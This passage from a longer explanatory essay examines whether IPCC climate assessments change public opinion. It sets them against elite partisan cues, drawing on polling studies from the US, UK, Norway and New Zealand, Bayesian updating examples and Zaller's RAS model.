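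These are clicks, and one keen user can account for many of them. Coverage in traditional media can also be sparse. When the IPCC published its volume on cutting emissions in April 2022, researchers searched more than 20 popular British and American news sites over three days and found 66 articles. Keating (2025), in *Media response to 2022 IPCC report suggests shift to ‘solutions-based reporting’*, reports that most of these articles passed on the IPCC's message that ways to reduce emissions already exist. In contrast, about half of the popular social media posts mentioned no solutions, and many expressed hopelessness. People could therefore have come away with opposite impressions of the report, depending on where they heard about it.

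In Britain the 2021 release coincided with a much larger jump, but in a different measure. Ipsos's monthly poll asks people to name the big issues facing the country. In August, 32% named pollution, the environment or climate change, 16 points more than in July, Dunne reported in *The Independent*. The interviews ran from 6 to 13 August, so some took place before the release. Ipsos's *Public concern about climate change and pollution doubles to a near-record level* (2021) also pointed to reports of fires and flooding, and to a steady rise in concern beforehand.

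This question measures salience, which responds quickly to the news. Concern about climate change was already high. Ipsos' *High levels of concern about climate change but scepticism whether Britons will* (2021) reports that 85% of Britons were concerned, based on interviews that ended on the day the IPCC report came out. The release may have reminded people of a worry they already had.

Polls taken months apart cannot separate the effect of an IPCC report from the effects of other events in the same period. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2021) found that the share of Americans who were "very worried" about global warming rose by ten percentage points between March and September 2021. During those months, the IPCC published a report, Hurricane Ida struck, and the Pacific Northwest had a summer of record heat.

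The release of an IPCC report can coincide with a loss of trust in climate scientists. In September 2013, when the first volume of the fifth assessment appeared, newspapers were reporting claims that temperatures had barely risen for 15 years. Soon afterwards, 47% of Britons thought the threat of climate change was as real as scientists said, and 39% thought it had been exaggerated. By the following spring the figures were 54% and 31%, according to YouGov's *Trust in climate scientists has recovered since controversies last year*. Trust in the scientists changed with the news, but belief in man-made climate change was stable throughout, averaging 54% over five surveys in twelve months.

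Statisticians can try to separate these influences by using a longer time series to relate changes in concern to the weather, the economy, press coverage and new science all at once. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, did this for the United States from 2002 to 2010 and found that scientific information had a minimal effect on concern. The IPCC has produced only six assessments in more than thirty years, which is very little data for estimating their effect this way.

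### Norwegians who had heard of the 1.5°C report

Another approach compares people who have heard of a report with people who have not. *Exposure to the IPCC special report on 1.5 °C global warming* (Ogunbode, Doran and Böhm, 2020) did this with a nationally representative Norwegian sample after the IPCC's October 2018 special report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. People who had heard of the report saw climate change as more of a threat and were more concerned about it. The link was modestly weaker among people on the political right, and exposure had no association with concern among those on the far right.

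Doran, Ogunbode and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposure to and learning from the IPCC special report on 1.5 °C* that Norwegians who had heard of the report were also more likely to support climate protests, plan to join one, and favour policies to limit warming.

Neither result shows that the report changed anyone. People who already worry about the climate read more about it, so they are more likely to notice a new report. This alone can produce a large difference. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people are worried and 500 are not, and that a report changes nobody's mind. If 60% of the worried and 30% of the unworried hear about it, the survey will look like this:

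| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard of the report | 300 | 150 | 67% |
| Did not hear of it | 200 | 350 | 36% |

The two groups differ by about 30 points even though the report had no effect. Something similar probably happened in the United States in 2021. Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to have heard a lot about the IPCC report (19% versus 8%), but in the weeks before its release they were already about three times as likely to be very concerned. Even after adjusting for party and education, researchers cannot easily account for how interested people already were in the climate.

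The lack of a link among far-right Norwegians also has more than one possible explanation. They may have heard the findings and rejected them, or they may have heard about the report mainly from its critics. Doran and colleagues also asked people to say in their own words what they had learned. The most common answers referred to how serious the crisis was, but others questioned whether the information was credible, so "exposure" covers very different experiences. Interviewing the same people before and after October 2018 would have shown whether those who heard about the report changed their views more than the rest. Even then, a growing interest in the climate could have led people both to hear about the report and to change their views.

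### How far a report should move a careful reader

Experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to pay attention by randomly assigning who reads the information. In an experiment by the economists Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov (2016), people who read about the scientific consensus became more likely to say that climate change was under way and that humans had caused it. They did not become more willing to donate money to combat it, or more convinced that governments had to act. Such information can therefore change the beliefs of people who read it, but the experiment did not measure how many would come across it in ordinary life.

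*Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (Freeman, Groom and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation in which the participants were neither irrational nor only paying lip service to the science. It models a policymaker who trusts the IPCC completely and follows Bayes' rule. It then calculates how far the IPCC's last two assessments should move that person's estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

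An earlier version of the paper, Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2025), in *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report points to increased willingness*, gives the details. The policymaker begins with an average estimate of 2°C but is very unsure of it. The fifth assessment implies an average of 3.2°C, also with wide uncertainty. The sixth implies 3.3°C with much less uncertainty. The model works with the logarithm of the warming, and the new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the IPCC's:

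*new estimate = w × IPCC's estimate + (1 − w) × old estimate*

The weight *w* depends on how precise each side is:

*w = (1 ÷ IPCC's variance) ÷ (1 ÷ IPCC's variance + 1 ÷ reader's variance)*

The more certain the scientists are compared with the reader, the more the reader should defer to them. With the paper's numbers, the reader should give the fifth assessment a weight of 68% and the sixth a weight of 92%.

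Willingness to pay to prevent climate damage depends on something slightly different. In the model it rises with the average of the *squared* warming, because extreme warming does disproportionate harm:

*average squared warming = (average warming)² + variance*

| | Before reading | After the fifth assessment only | After the sixth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warming expected | 2.0°C | 2.46°C | 3.09°C |
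| Chance of more than 6°C | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Average squared warming | 8.0 | 7.6 | 10.1 |

After the fifth assessment, the policymaker expects more warming but is slightly less willing to pay to prevent it, because the report has made a catastrophe seem less likely. After the sixth, the policymaker is willing to pay more, because the increase in expected warming outweighs the smaller risk of an extreme outcome. A person can therefore consistently accept the science, expect more warming and still not want more action.

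This shows only that such a reaction can be rational. The people in Deryugina and Shurchkov's experiment saw a statement of consensus rather than a range for climate sensitivity, and probably few of them were weighing the chance of 6°C. Distrust or the cost of acting could explain their answers equally well.

The model is more useful as a benchmark. It implies that a trusting reader with these starting beliefs should raise their estimate by more than a degree after one report, a large change. Polls could miss this change, because someone who moves from 2°C to 3.09°C would say both times that global warming is happening. The benchmark also applies only to people who have not absorbed the earlier reports. Freeman and colleagues do not model someone who reads both assessments in turn, because the two rely on much of the same evidence. A public that had already heard the IPCC's main message in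 2001 and 2007 had less reason to change its mind in 2013 or 2021. Flat polls around a release are therefore weak evidence that people are closed to evidence, and stronger evidence that another report adds little by itself.

### The case that reports work slowly

Defenders of the IPCC can reply that its reports are unlikely to cause a sudden rise in public belief, because few people read them. But journalists, teachers, judges and diplomats use the reports for years, and the public learns the findings second-hand.

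The best evidence for gradual change comes from New Zealand, where researchers have surveyed the same people every year. Milfont, Wilson and Sibley (2017), in *The public's belief in climate change and its human cause are increasing*, followed 10,436 people who had answered at least three annual surveys. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that climate change is real rose from 5.39 in 2009 to 5.82 in 2015, and their average agreement that humans cause it rose from 4.79 to 5.34. Because these were the same people, a change in who took part cannot explain the rise.

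Belief grew fastest from about 2013, when the fifth assessment began to appear, but this is weak evidence that the IPCC caused the growth. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, which cannot show a jump at a particular date, and a straight line fitted the data almost as well. The study also had no comparison group of New Zealanders who had not encountered the IPCC's findings. Warmer weather, the press or a change in what friends thought could have produced the same curve.

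The evidence for each of the slow routes is uneven:

- **Journalists** do pass on the IPCC's main messages, as the coverage in April 2022 shows. But the message may not become stronger with repetition. *Framing the climate crisis* found little change between 2013 and 2022 in the tone and content of news stories about IPCC reports.
- **Schools** should make younger people more accepting than older ones. In Morning Consult's 2021 polls, Generation Z adults were on average the most concerned and Generation X the least. The young also have longer to live with the consequences and get their news from different places, so schooling is only one possible reason.
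- **Courts** have used the reports directly. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on IPCC findings when it upheld an order that the government cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020.
- **Negotiators** used the first assessment in preparing the UN climate treaty of 1992, and at the Paris conference in 2015 governments asked for the report on 1.5°C.

IPCC reports could also influence public belief through protest movements. Axios credits the 2018 report with helping to fuel the school strikes associated with the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg. Thunberg had begun striking that August, two months before the report came out, so it cannot have started the movement, but it gave the strikers an authoritative document to quote.

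The courts and the treaties are the strongest of these examples, but in both, reports influenced policy without first changing public opinion. A judge can act on an IPCC finding that most voters have never heard of. These examples support the value of assessments, but the middle step of the simple model, from assessment to public acceptance, is as doubtful as before.

The slow account is also hard to test, because every country received the same reports at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. It does imply that belief should rise gradually over the decades. The New Zealand data fit this, as does the worldwide fall in "don't know" answers. The American figures on the cause of warming fit poorly, unless something else offset the effect of the reports. That is possible, since the nearly flat national average combines a rise among Democrats with a fall among Republicans.

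## Elite cues compared with scientific information

Democrats and Republicans had access to the same IPCC reports, so the reports can't alone explain why the two groups' views on the cause of global warming diverged. Many political scientists think party leaders caused the divergence.

### How a cue works

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or other prominent figure that people use as a shortcut to their own opinion. Few voters have time to study atmospheric physics, so they look for someone they trust who seems to know the answer. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, reviews the research on such shortcuts and counts party among the most powerful. A party cue works in four steps:

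1. A politician takes a position. Suppose a Republican senator dismisses global warming as a hoax.
2. The news reports the remark.
3. A voter hears it and recognises the speaker as a Republican.
4. A Republican voter moves towards the senator's view, while a Democratic voter may move away from it.

The process can break down at any step. Politicians may say little about an issue. Of the 401,539 tweets that 518 members of Congress posted in the six months before the 2020 election, only 5,350, about 1.3%, were about the climate (Wynes, 2022). The news may also not show that the parties disagree. According to Guber, House Democrats already had a stronger environmental voting record than Republicans in the 1970s. Yet in one of Gallup's first polls on global warming, in 1989, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans worried about it a great deal or a fair amount. *The great divide* (Carmichael,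 Brulle and Huxster, 2017) starts from that poll.

Party labels affect whom people listen to as well as how they react, and voters may avoid politicians from the other side. *Why we stopped listening to the other side* (Arendt, Northup and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 827 people in which Americans strongly preferred speeches by their own party's politicians when the party labels were prominent.

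Following a cue can be good reasoning under Bayes' rule. Diana, a Republican, thinks there is a 20% chance that global warming is a serious danger. She thinks a Democratic senator would call it serious 90% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, so a Democrat's warning raises her belief only to 22%. She thinks a Republican senator would call it serious 50% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it were not. That ratio is 5, so a Republican's warning raises her belief to 56%. If the Republican dismisses the danger instead, her belief falls to 12%.

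### Nine years of American concern

The best-known study comparing elite cues with scientific information, by Brulle and colleagues, found that the information had little effect on Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. No pollster had asked the same climate question often enough to track concern closely, so the researchers combined 74 surveys into one quarterly index. The surveys contained 14 different questions from six polling organisations and had 84,086 respondents in total, according to Ohio State University's press release, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012).

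The index uses political scientist James Stimson's method, which tracks relative changes in the answers to each question. Suppose the share of respondents who "worry a great deal" rises from 30% to 33% in one pollster's surveys, and the share who see "a major threat" rises from 60% to 66% in another's. Both shares have risen by a tenth, so the index rises by a tenth. This produces a long series from scattered polls, but it assumes that worry and perceived threat rise and fall together, which is not always true.

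The researchers then looked for causes of the ups and downs:

| Possible cause | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Extreme weather | Events such as droughts, floods and heat waves |
| Scientific information | Journal articles, stories in popular science magazines, releases of major assessments |
| Media coverage | Number of news stories on climate change |
| Elite cues | Press statements by Democrats and Republicans in Congress, votes on climate bills, hearings |
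| Advocacy | Climate stories in environmental and conservative magazines, *New York Times* mentions of *An Inconvenient Truth* |

The analysis also included economic output, unemployment, the oil price and American war deaths. A regression finds the weights on all these series that most closely reproduce the index. The two largest effects came from Congress: Democrats' statements in favour of action were associated with higher concern, and Republicans' votes against environmental bills with lower concern. The economy had the next largest effect, and weather had none. More media coverage was also associated with higher concern, but the coverage mostly followed politicians' actions and the state of the economy.

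Scientific information had more effect in the study than its reputation suggests. In *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, a summary for a general audience, Brulle and Jenkins (2012) report that journal articles made no difference, major assessments and popular magazines had a slight effect, and *An Inconvenient Truth* had a strong but brief one.

The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until the end of 2005. It then climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, while the Republican senator John McCain and others were working with Democrats on climate bills. In 2008 Republicans began to vote against such measures more often, unemployment rose, and by the end of the year the index was below 45. It recovered briefly in the spring of 2009, when House Democrats were promoting a climate bill, and then fell back. Jenkins said in the press release that the politics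 overwhelms the science.

### How far the numbers support that conclusion

Nine years contain only 36 quarters. According to State of the Planet's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change*, the model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in concern, which sounds conclusive. But the researchers had at least a dozen series to choose from even before they counted weather, news and science. Twelve series of random numbers would also appear to explain part of the variation. On average that part is

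*number of series ÷ (number of quarters − 1) = 12 ÷ 35 = 0.34*

or 34%. Series that drift slowly up and down, as concern does, can match each other even better by chance. Nobody should take the model for pure luck, since the effects of votes and statements are in the direction one would expect. The 80% is just much less impressive than it would be with several hundred quarters.

The researchers report a stricter test in a note. Concern in one quarter usually resembles concern in the quarter before, so they added the previous quarter's index to the regression. None of the other variables, including politicians' statements and votes, remained statistically significant. The researchers set this result aside because statisticians have shown that adding the previous quarter's value can hide real effects when the causes themselves follow trends. That argument is reasonable, but the study's main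 finding still depends on leaving out the previous quarter's index, and experts disagree about whether to do so.

The period also included only one recession. Unemployment rose while Republicans were turning against climate bills, and either could have lowered public concern. A single episode provides little data for a regression to separate the two effects.

The study measured scientific information less well than it measured politics. It counted articles and reports, which shows how much scientists and magazines published but not how much people read or understood. If a typical assessment reached as few people as the IPCC's August 2021 release did, the study shows that publishing information had a weak effect, but not what would happen if people absorbed it. The nine years also included very few major assessments, and the most important, the IPCC's in 2007, came out while Gore's film was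 still winning prizes, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

Information can also reach voters through politicians. Suppose an IPCC report raises the index by 0.5 points directly and prompts Democrats to issue statements that raise it by another 2 points. The report's total effect is 2.5 points. A regression that includes the statements will attribute 0.5 points to the report and 2 to the politicians, although the politicians would not have made the statements without the report.

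Members of Congress may also talk about the climate because voters are already worried about it. Public concern started to rise in early 2006, a year before Democrats took control of Congress and its hearings. Wynes offers some evidence against this explanation, because support for climate action among a legislator's constituents was only weakly related to how often the legislator tweeted in favour of it. But this finding compares legislators with one another at one time, so it doesn't rule out that a whole party speaks up when national polls turn in its favour.

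In the study, concern rose and fell with political conflict much more than with the number of publications, but this doesn't show that voters would have reacted the same way if politicians had never heard from scientists.

### The same question with more data

*Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) extended the period to 2013 and used structural equation modelling, which can estimate indirect effects. Researchers specify which variables may influence which, for example that politicians influence news coverage and coverage influences public concern, and then estimate the strength of all these links at once. This suits the problem better than a single regression, although the results cannot show an influence that the researchers left out. In this study, politicians, advocacy, the economy and the weather all affected concern, while scientific information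 had no effect. Media coverage again mattered but was largely a product of politics and the economy.

Weather made no difference in the first study. The later study covered three more years, including 2012, which had a severe drought and Hurricane Sandy. It also used a different method, so either the added years or the new method could explain the change in results.

Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster looked at Democrats and Republicans separately. They combined 145 polls from 2001 to 2014 into one index for each party and analysed the change from each quarter to the next, which largely removes the problem of slow drift. The three studies share authors and much of their polling data, but they disagree about both science and weather:

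| Study | Scientific information | Extreme weather |
|---|---|---|
| Brulle and colleagues, 2002–2010 | Slight effect of major reports and popular magazines | No effect |
| Carmichael and Brulle, 2002–2013 | No effect | Some effect |
| Carmichael and colleagues, 2001–2014 | Popular magazines raised Democrats' concern; major reports had no effect on either party | No effect on Democrats; Republicans became less concerned |

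A rise of one standard deviation (a typical-sized change) in the number of climate stories in popular magazines was associated with a rise of 0.42 standard deviations in Democrats' concern, but almost no change in Republicans' (−0.01). If this reflects a real effect, information does change minds, but it also widens the partisan gap.

The magazines' apparent effect may not be real. Magazines probably run more climate stories when newspapers do, and *New York Times* coverage alone accounted for more than half of the variation in Democrats' concern. With only 54 quarters of data, Carmichael and colleagues could not put all the causes into one model, so they tested them in small groups. They warn that the small number of cases may explain why they found no effect of some causes. For Republicans, the best predictors were economic, above all unemployment. Politicians' statements and votes were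 not in any of the models, so the study cannot show whether elite cues matter more than scientific information.

### Republican backlash against Democratic messengers

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, examined cues about climate change from Republican and Democratic leaders separately. They used nearly 200 polls to measure climate scepticism by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986 to 2014, and used software to search news stories for messages that could have influenced it. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republicans became more sceptical largely in reaction to Democratic messengers.

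This can be true even though Brulle and colleagues found that Democrats' statements raised national concern. For example, if the two parties are of equal size, and Democratic speeches raise concern by six points among Democrats but lower it by two among Republicans, national concern rises by two points while the partisan gap grows by eight. A campaigner who looked only at the national figure would think the speeches had worked.

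On Twitter, Republicans heard more about the climate from Democrats than from their own leaders. Wynes counted 4,881 tweets that promoted awareness of climate change or supported action, and Democrats posted 92% of them. Only 138 tweets took the opposite side, all from Republicans. If voters move away from their opponents' positions, Republican leaders can leave their supporters sceptical by saying almost nothing about the climate.

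Backlash is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule than ordinary cue-taking. Diana's belief should fall after a Democrat's warning only if she thinks Democrats warn of global warming more often when it is harmless than when it is dangerous, which makes little sense. A more plausible explanation is a loss of trust in scientists. In the food additive example, Anna's belief rose from 20% to 50% because she trusted the panel. If the party she opposes then makes the panel's finding a campaign issue, she may decide that the panel was on that party's side and would have announced a danger whether or not the additive was dangerous. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1, and her belief returns to 20% without her having learned anything new about the additive.

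The polling data cannot prove that Democrats caused the backlash, because Republicans were also hearing attacks on the science from their own side. Conservatives had fought the Kyoto treaty in the 1990s partly by questioning whether the problem was real, and by 2002 consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters, as Guber recounts. The parties were also moving apart on many other issues. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment that showed party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They present it as further evidence that the cues themselves changed opinions. The participants are not a representative sample, but they were randomly assigned, so the comparison between them is fair.

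Other research supports the idea that people pay attention to what the opposing party's leaders want. *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?* (Hertz, 2021) repeated a survey experiment by Anthony Fowler and William Howell and found that partisans changed their policy views in response to leaders of either party.

### Experiments in which cues worked

In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested whether party cues can outweigh strong arguments. Participants read about offshore oil drilling and a law to give legal status to some young immigrants. The researchers varied the strength of the arguments on each side and whether they described the parties as far apart or only mildly divided. Participants who read that the parties were mildly divided tended to side with the stronger argument. Those who read that the parties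 were far apart followed their own party even if the other side had the better case, and they were more confident in their opinions. By this account, conflict between leaders makes voters less responsive to evidence, which is one of the two parts of hardening.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, used a national survey experiment on two subjects that scientists regard as settled. The results suggest that Americans would doubt man-made warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about evolution. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. One likely reason is that people learn what to think about evolution from family and church,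 long before they pay attention to politicians. Elite cues probably have the most influence on subjects where people have no earlier source of opinion.

Diana's reaction to a Republican's warning has some experimental support. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* compared Republicans with other messengers who told people about the scientific consensus. Republicans who spoke against their party's interest were the most persuasive, although the effect varied with the listener's party.

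Some of the same reasoning appears in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). Scott Pruitt, the Republican head of the Environmental Protection Agency, had publicly rejected climate science. Over the year to 2018, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity for global warming fell from 40% to 35% in Gallup's polls, and the share who thought scientists agreed fell from 53% to 42%. The researchers thought Pruitt had probably contributed, though the poll figures do not show that he caused either fall. If each poll included about 300 Republicans, a change of less than about eight points could easily be chance, so the 11-point fall is worth explaining but the five-point fall may be chance.

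### Experiments in which cues failed

Participants in most cue experiments read a short text that clearly states each party's position. Real news stories include much other information, and readers may skip the sentence that gives the party's position. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, tested cues as they appear in everyday reporting and found that most people barely changed their policy views. Experiments with clearer cues may therefore exaggerate the effect of one news story. These experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of years of repetition, which no experiment has reproduced.

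People can also put party aside under the right conditions. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook asked people for their views on an energy law. The influence of party depended on whether the researchers had explicitly encouraged people to form an accurate opinion, and on whether the law had some supporters in both parties. The parties did not have to agree fully. This is encouraging for efforts to keep an issue from dividing voters, because it is easier to find a few prominent dissenters in each party than to unite Congress.

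*Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) presents evidence that people who read news about a deeply divided public react against the division by adopting more moderate positions, but also come to dislike the other party more.

In Deryugina and Shurchkov's experiment, scientific information changed beliefs without any politician's endorsement. Together with the polling studies, this suggests that scientific information can persuade people who read it, but that in ordinary life they are more likely to come across a politician's opinion.

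### Countries where party leaders agreed

If disagreement among leaders divides the public, voters should be less divided where and when leaders agree. The United States in the early 1990s is one such case. In 1990, Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act, partly to protect the ozone layer. The bill received 89 votes in the Senate and passed the House by 401 to 25. Guber notes that its supporters included Mitch McConnell, who later led Senate Republicans against limits on carbon pollution, and Jim Inhofe, who in 2015 threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. By 2013, the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress were more than 70 points apart on the League of Conservation Voters' 100-point scale of environmental voting.

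Conservatives' opinions changed along with their leaders' message. Tesler found that in the 1990s, before the news media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. By the 2000s, their leaders' message had changed but their values had not changed much, which counts against the view that those values were always bound to make them reject the science.

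Comparisons between countries give less clear evidence for the same conclusion. If people learn their climate views from party leaders, those who follow politics most closely should be the most divided. Tesler found that the United States was the only country where interest in politics significantly predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

Other countries have partisan gaps too. In Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, people on the left were significantly more likely than people on the right to see climate change as a major threat, according to a 2015 Pew poll of 40 countries that Guber cites. Germany had this gap even though its two largest parties were governing together and both supported cutting emissions. Agreement between leaders therefore does not prevent a gap, though it may keep one from growing as large as in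 the United States. Australia, where party leaders have fought over climate policy for years, has one of the deepest divides.

Fossil fuels complicate the comparison because they could divide leaders and voters for the same economic reason, even if neither group influenced the other. Guber notes that political division over the climate seems most common in wealthy democracies with high emissions and large reserves of coal, oil or gas. In these countries, the industry has reason to lobby politicians, and many voters depend on it for work.

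Britain allows a comparison within one country. From 2006 to 2010 its three main parties largely agreed on climate policy, and most Conservative MPs supported the Climate Change Act of 2008, which made cutting emissions a legal duty. The agreement weakened after 2010, partly, according to Guber, because of austerity and the rise of the UK Independence Party. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act. The physics and most of the economic interests are much the same as in 2008, so if Conservative voters now become markedly more sceptical, the most likely reason will be their leaders' change of position.

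## Why better informed partisans can disagree more

Tesler found that greater interest in politics is associated with more doubt about climate change among American conservatives and more belief in it among liberals. The simple model, in which knowledge leads to policy, predicts instead that people who learn more about a danger will move closer to the experts and so to one another. Other American data mostly support Tesler's finding, but researchers disagree about the reason for it.

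### Three Gallup polls

Guber used Gallup polls taken ten years apart to measure worry about six environmental problems, including global warming, on a scale from 0 to 18. The table shows regression estimates of the gap in worry between a liberal Democrat and an otherwise similar conservative Republican, and of the shares due to party and ideology.

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 1.03 | 2.13 | 4.46 |
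| Part due to party | 0.74 | 1.02 | 1.92 |
| Part due to ideology | 0.30 | 1.10 | 2.54 |
| Variation in worry that the regression explains | 2% | 5% | 16% |

The parts don't quite add up because of rounding. By 2010 ideology contributed more to the gap than party did.

In 1989, the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming were one point apart. The gap was 40 points in 2011, according to Discover's *U.S. Public on Global Warming*, and 35 points in 2013, according to Gallup's *Republican Skepticism Toward Global Warming Eases* (2013). By 2017 it was 54 points, based on the figures in Norman (2017), *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming*.

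In 2010, 82% of people told Gallup they understood global warming very or fairly well. Democrats who said this were more worried than other Democrats, while Republicans who said it were much less worried than other Republicans. Guber concludes that people divide by party only as they learn about the issue and their party's position on it.

That goes somewhat beyond the data. Gallup interviewed different people each time, so the polls show that informed partisans disagree more, but not that anyone changed their mind when they became informed. Claimed understanding is also a poor measure of knowledge. In a Yale study from the same year, which Guber cites in the later review, 49% of Americans thought the space program contributed to global warming. Earlier studies also conflicted. In 2000, Krosnick and colleagues found stronger sorting among people who said they knew little, but in 2008 Dunlap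 and McCright found the reverse.

### How attention widens a gap

Zaller's theory explains why attentive people might divide first. It is known as the RAS model, for "receive, accept, sample". *John Zaller's RAS Model* sets out its assumptions, which amount to three steps:

1. **Receive.** The more closely people follow an issue, the more messages about it they hear and understand.
2. **Accept.** People resist messages that clash with their loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
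3. **Sample.** When a pollster calls, people average whatever reasons come to mind most easily.

Suppose Democratic and Republican leaders each send ten messages about global warming in a year. Attentive voters hear eight from each side, and inattentive voters hear two from each. Attentive voters know who is speaking, so they accept 90% of what they hear from their own party and 10% of what they hear from the other. Inattentive voters often miss the party label, so they accept 60% from their own party and 40% from the other. Everyone starts with one reason to worry about warming and one reason not to.

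If all the leaders warn of danger, an attentive voter in either party accepts eight warnings and ends the year with nine reasons to worry out of ten. If Republican leaders express doubt instead, an attentive Republican accepts 7.2 doubts and only 0.8 warnings, on average:

*share of reasons to worry = (1 + 0.8) ÷ (2 + 8) = 18%*

| | Leaders agree: both parties | Leaders divide: Democrats | Leaders divide: Republicans | Gap when leaders divide |
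|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive voters | 90% | 82% | 18% | 64 points |
| Inattentive voters | 75% | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

Voters treat messages the same way whether party leaders agree or divide. Paying attention makes people in both parties more worried while leaders agree, but it drives the parties apart once leaders divide.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, reports a 2008 survey of registered voters that fits this pattern. Party differences over government action against global warming, taxes, gun control and the Iraq War were largest among the best-informed voters. In the best-informed quarter, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq favoured action on warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. It is hard to see how anyone could infer either position from the other, so Zaller thinks most people take both from their party.

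The budget deficit is an even clearer case. In 2007, under a Republican president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. By 2011, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more likely to do so. In both years, the gap between the parties was widest among the best informed.

These surveys can't rule out that informed people reasoned their way to their party's position. Opinion on the Vietnam War is better evidence against this. From 1964 to 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war because they mostly heard the dominant, pro-war message. Highly informed liberals turned against it because they had also begun to hear from its critics. If both groups had only been reasoning from liberal values, they should have moved in the same direction.

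Zaller has since limited the theory in ways that matter for scientific assessments. The 1992 book gave experts a leading role in creating the ideas that parties pass on to voters. Zaller now thinks activists and interest groups matter more. Voters also resist party leaders on issues they care about deeply, and some switched parties over abortion instead of changing their views on it.

### Science knowledge and education

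In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested people's knowledge directly instead of asking them how much they knew. A representative sample of 1,540 Americans answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and attempted 14 word problems. They then rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10.

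The researchers grouped people by worldview rather than party. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranks and dislike interference with individual choices, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective responsibility, rated it at 7.4. The gap was wider among people with high scores, whereas it should have been narrower if ignorance caused it. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of +0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap on nuclear power also widened with knowledge.

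The gap widened only slightly. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation (0.12 squared). The results are therefore good evidence that science knowledge does not close the gap, but weak evidence that it widens the gap much.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, looked for the same pattern on six subjects in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. The table shows whether the gap between liberals and conservatives was significantly wider among people with more of each kind of education or knowledge.

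| Topic | Respondents | General education | Science education | Science test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Big Bang | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | 141 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No | No | No |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | No | No | No |

The climate result is shaky by itself because only 141 people answered all the relevant questions, but it agrees with several larger studies. The last two rows are the most informative because they cover nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which are controversial but had not become part of the conflict between left and right. On these subjects, knowledge did not divide people by politics. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Perceptions of Science in America* reports that Americans with postgraduate degrees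 or more science knowledge were the most likely to agree with scientists on genetically modified food. Zaller's model would predict this for a subject on which party leaders have not taken sides.

Educated people can be more divided without being worse informed. *Understanding factual belief polarization* points out that ideology is most closely linked to views on climate change among highly educated people, yet they are less likely than others to reject the scientific consensus.

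### Protecting the group or trusting different sources

Kahan and colleagues explain their results by motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to reach. People may notice evidence for that conclusion more readily, rate it as stronger, and search other evidence for flaws. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends at work, while the worker's opinion has no measurable effect on the climate. People can therefore benefit from believing what their friends believe, and those who are good with numbers and evidence are better at finding reasons to do so.

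Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that much of this evidence has another explanation. People may want the truth but disagree about who is likely to tell it. Anna and Ben both started at 20% in the food additive example. After the panel's announcement, Anna, who trusted the panel, rose to 50%, while Ben, who did not, stayed at 20%.

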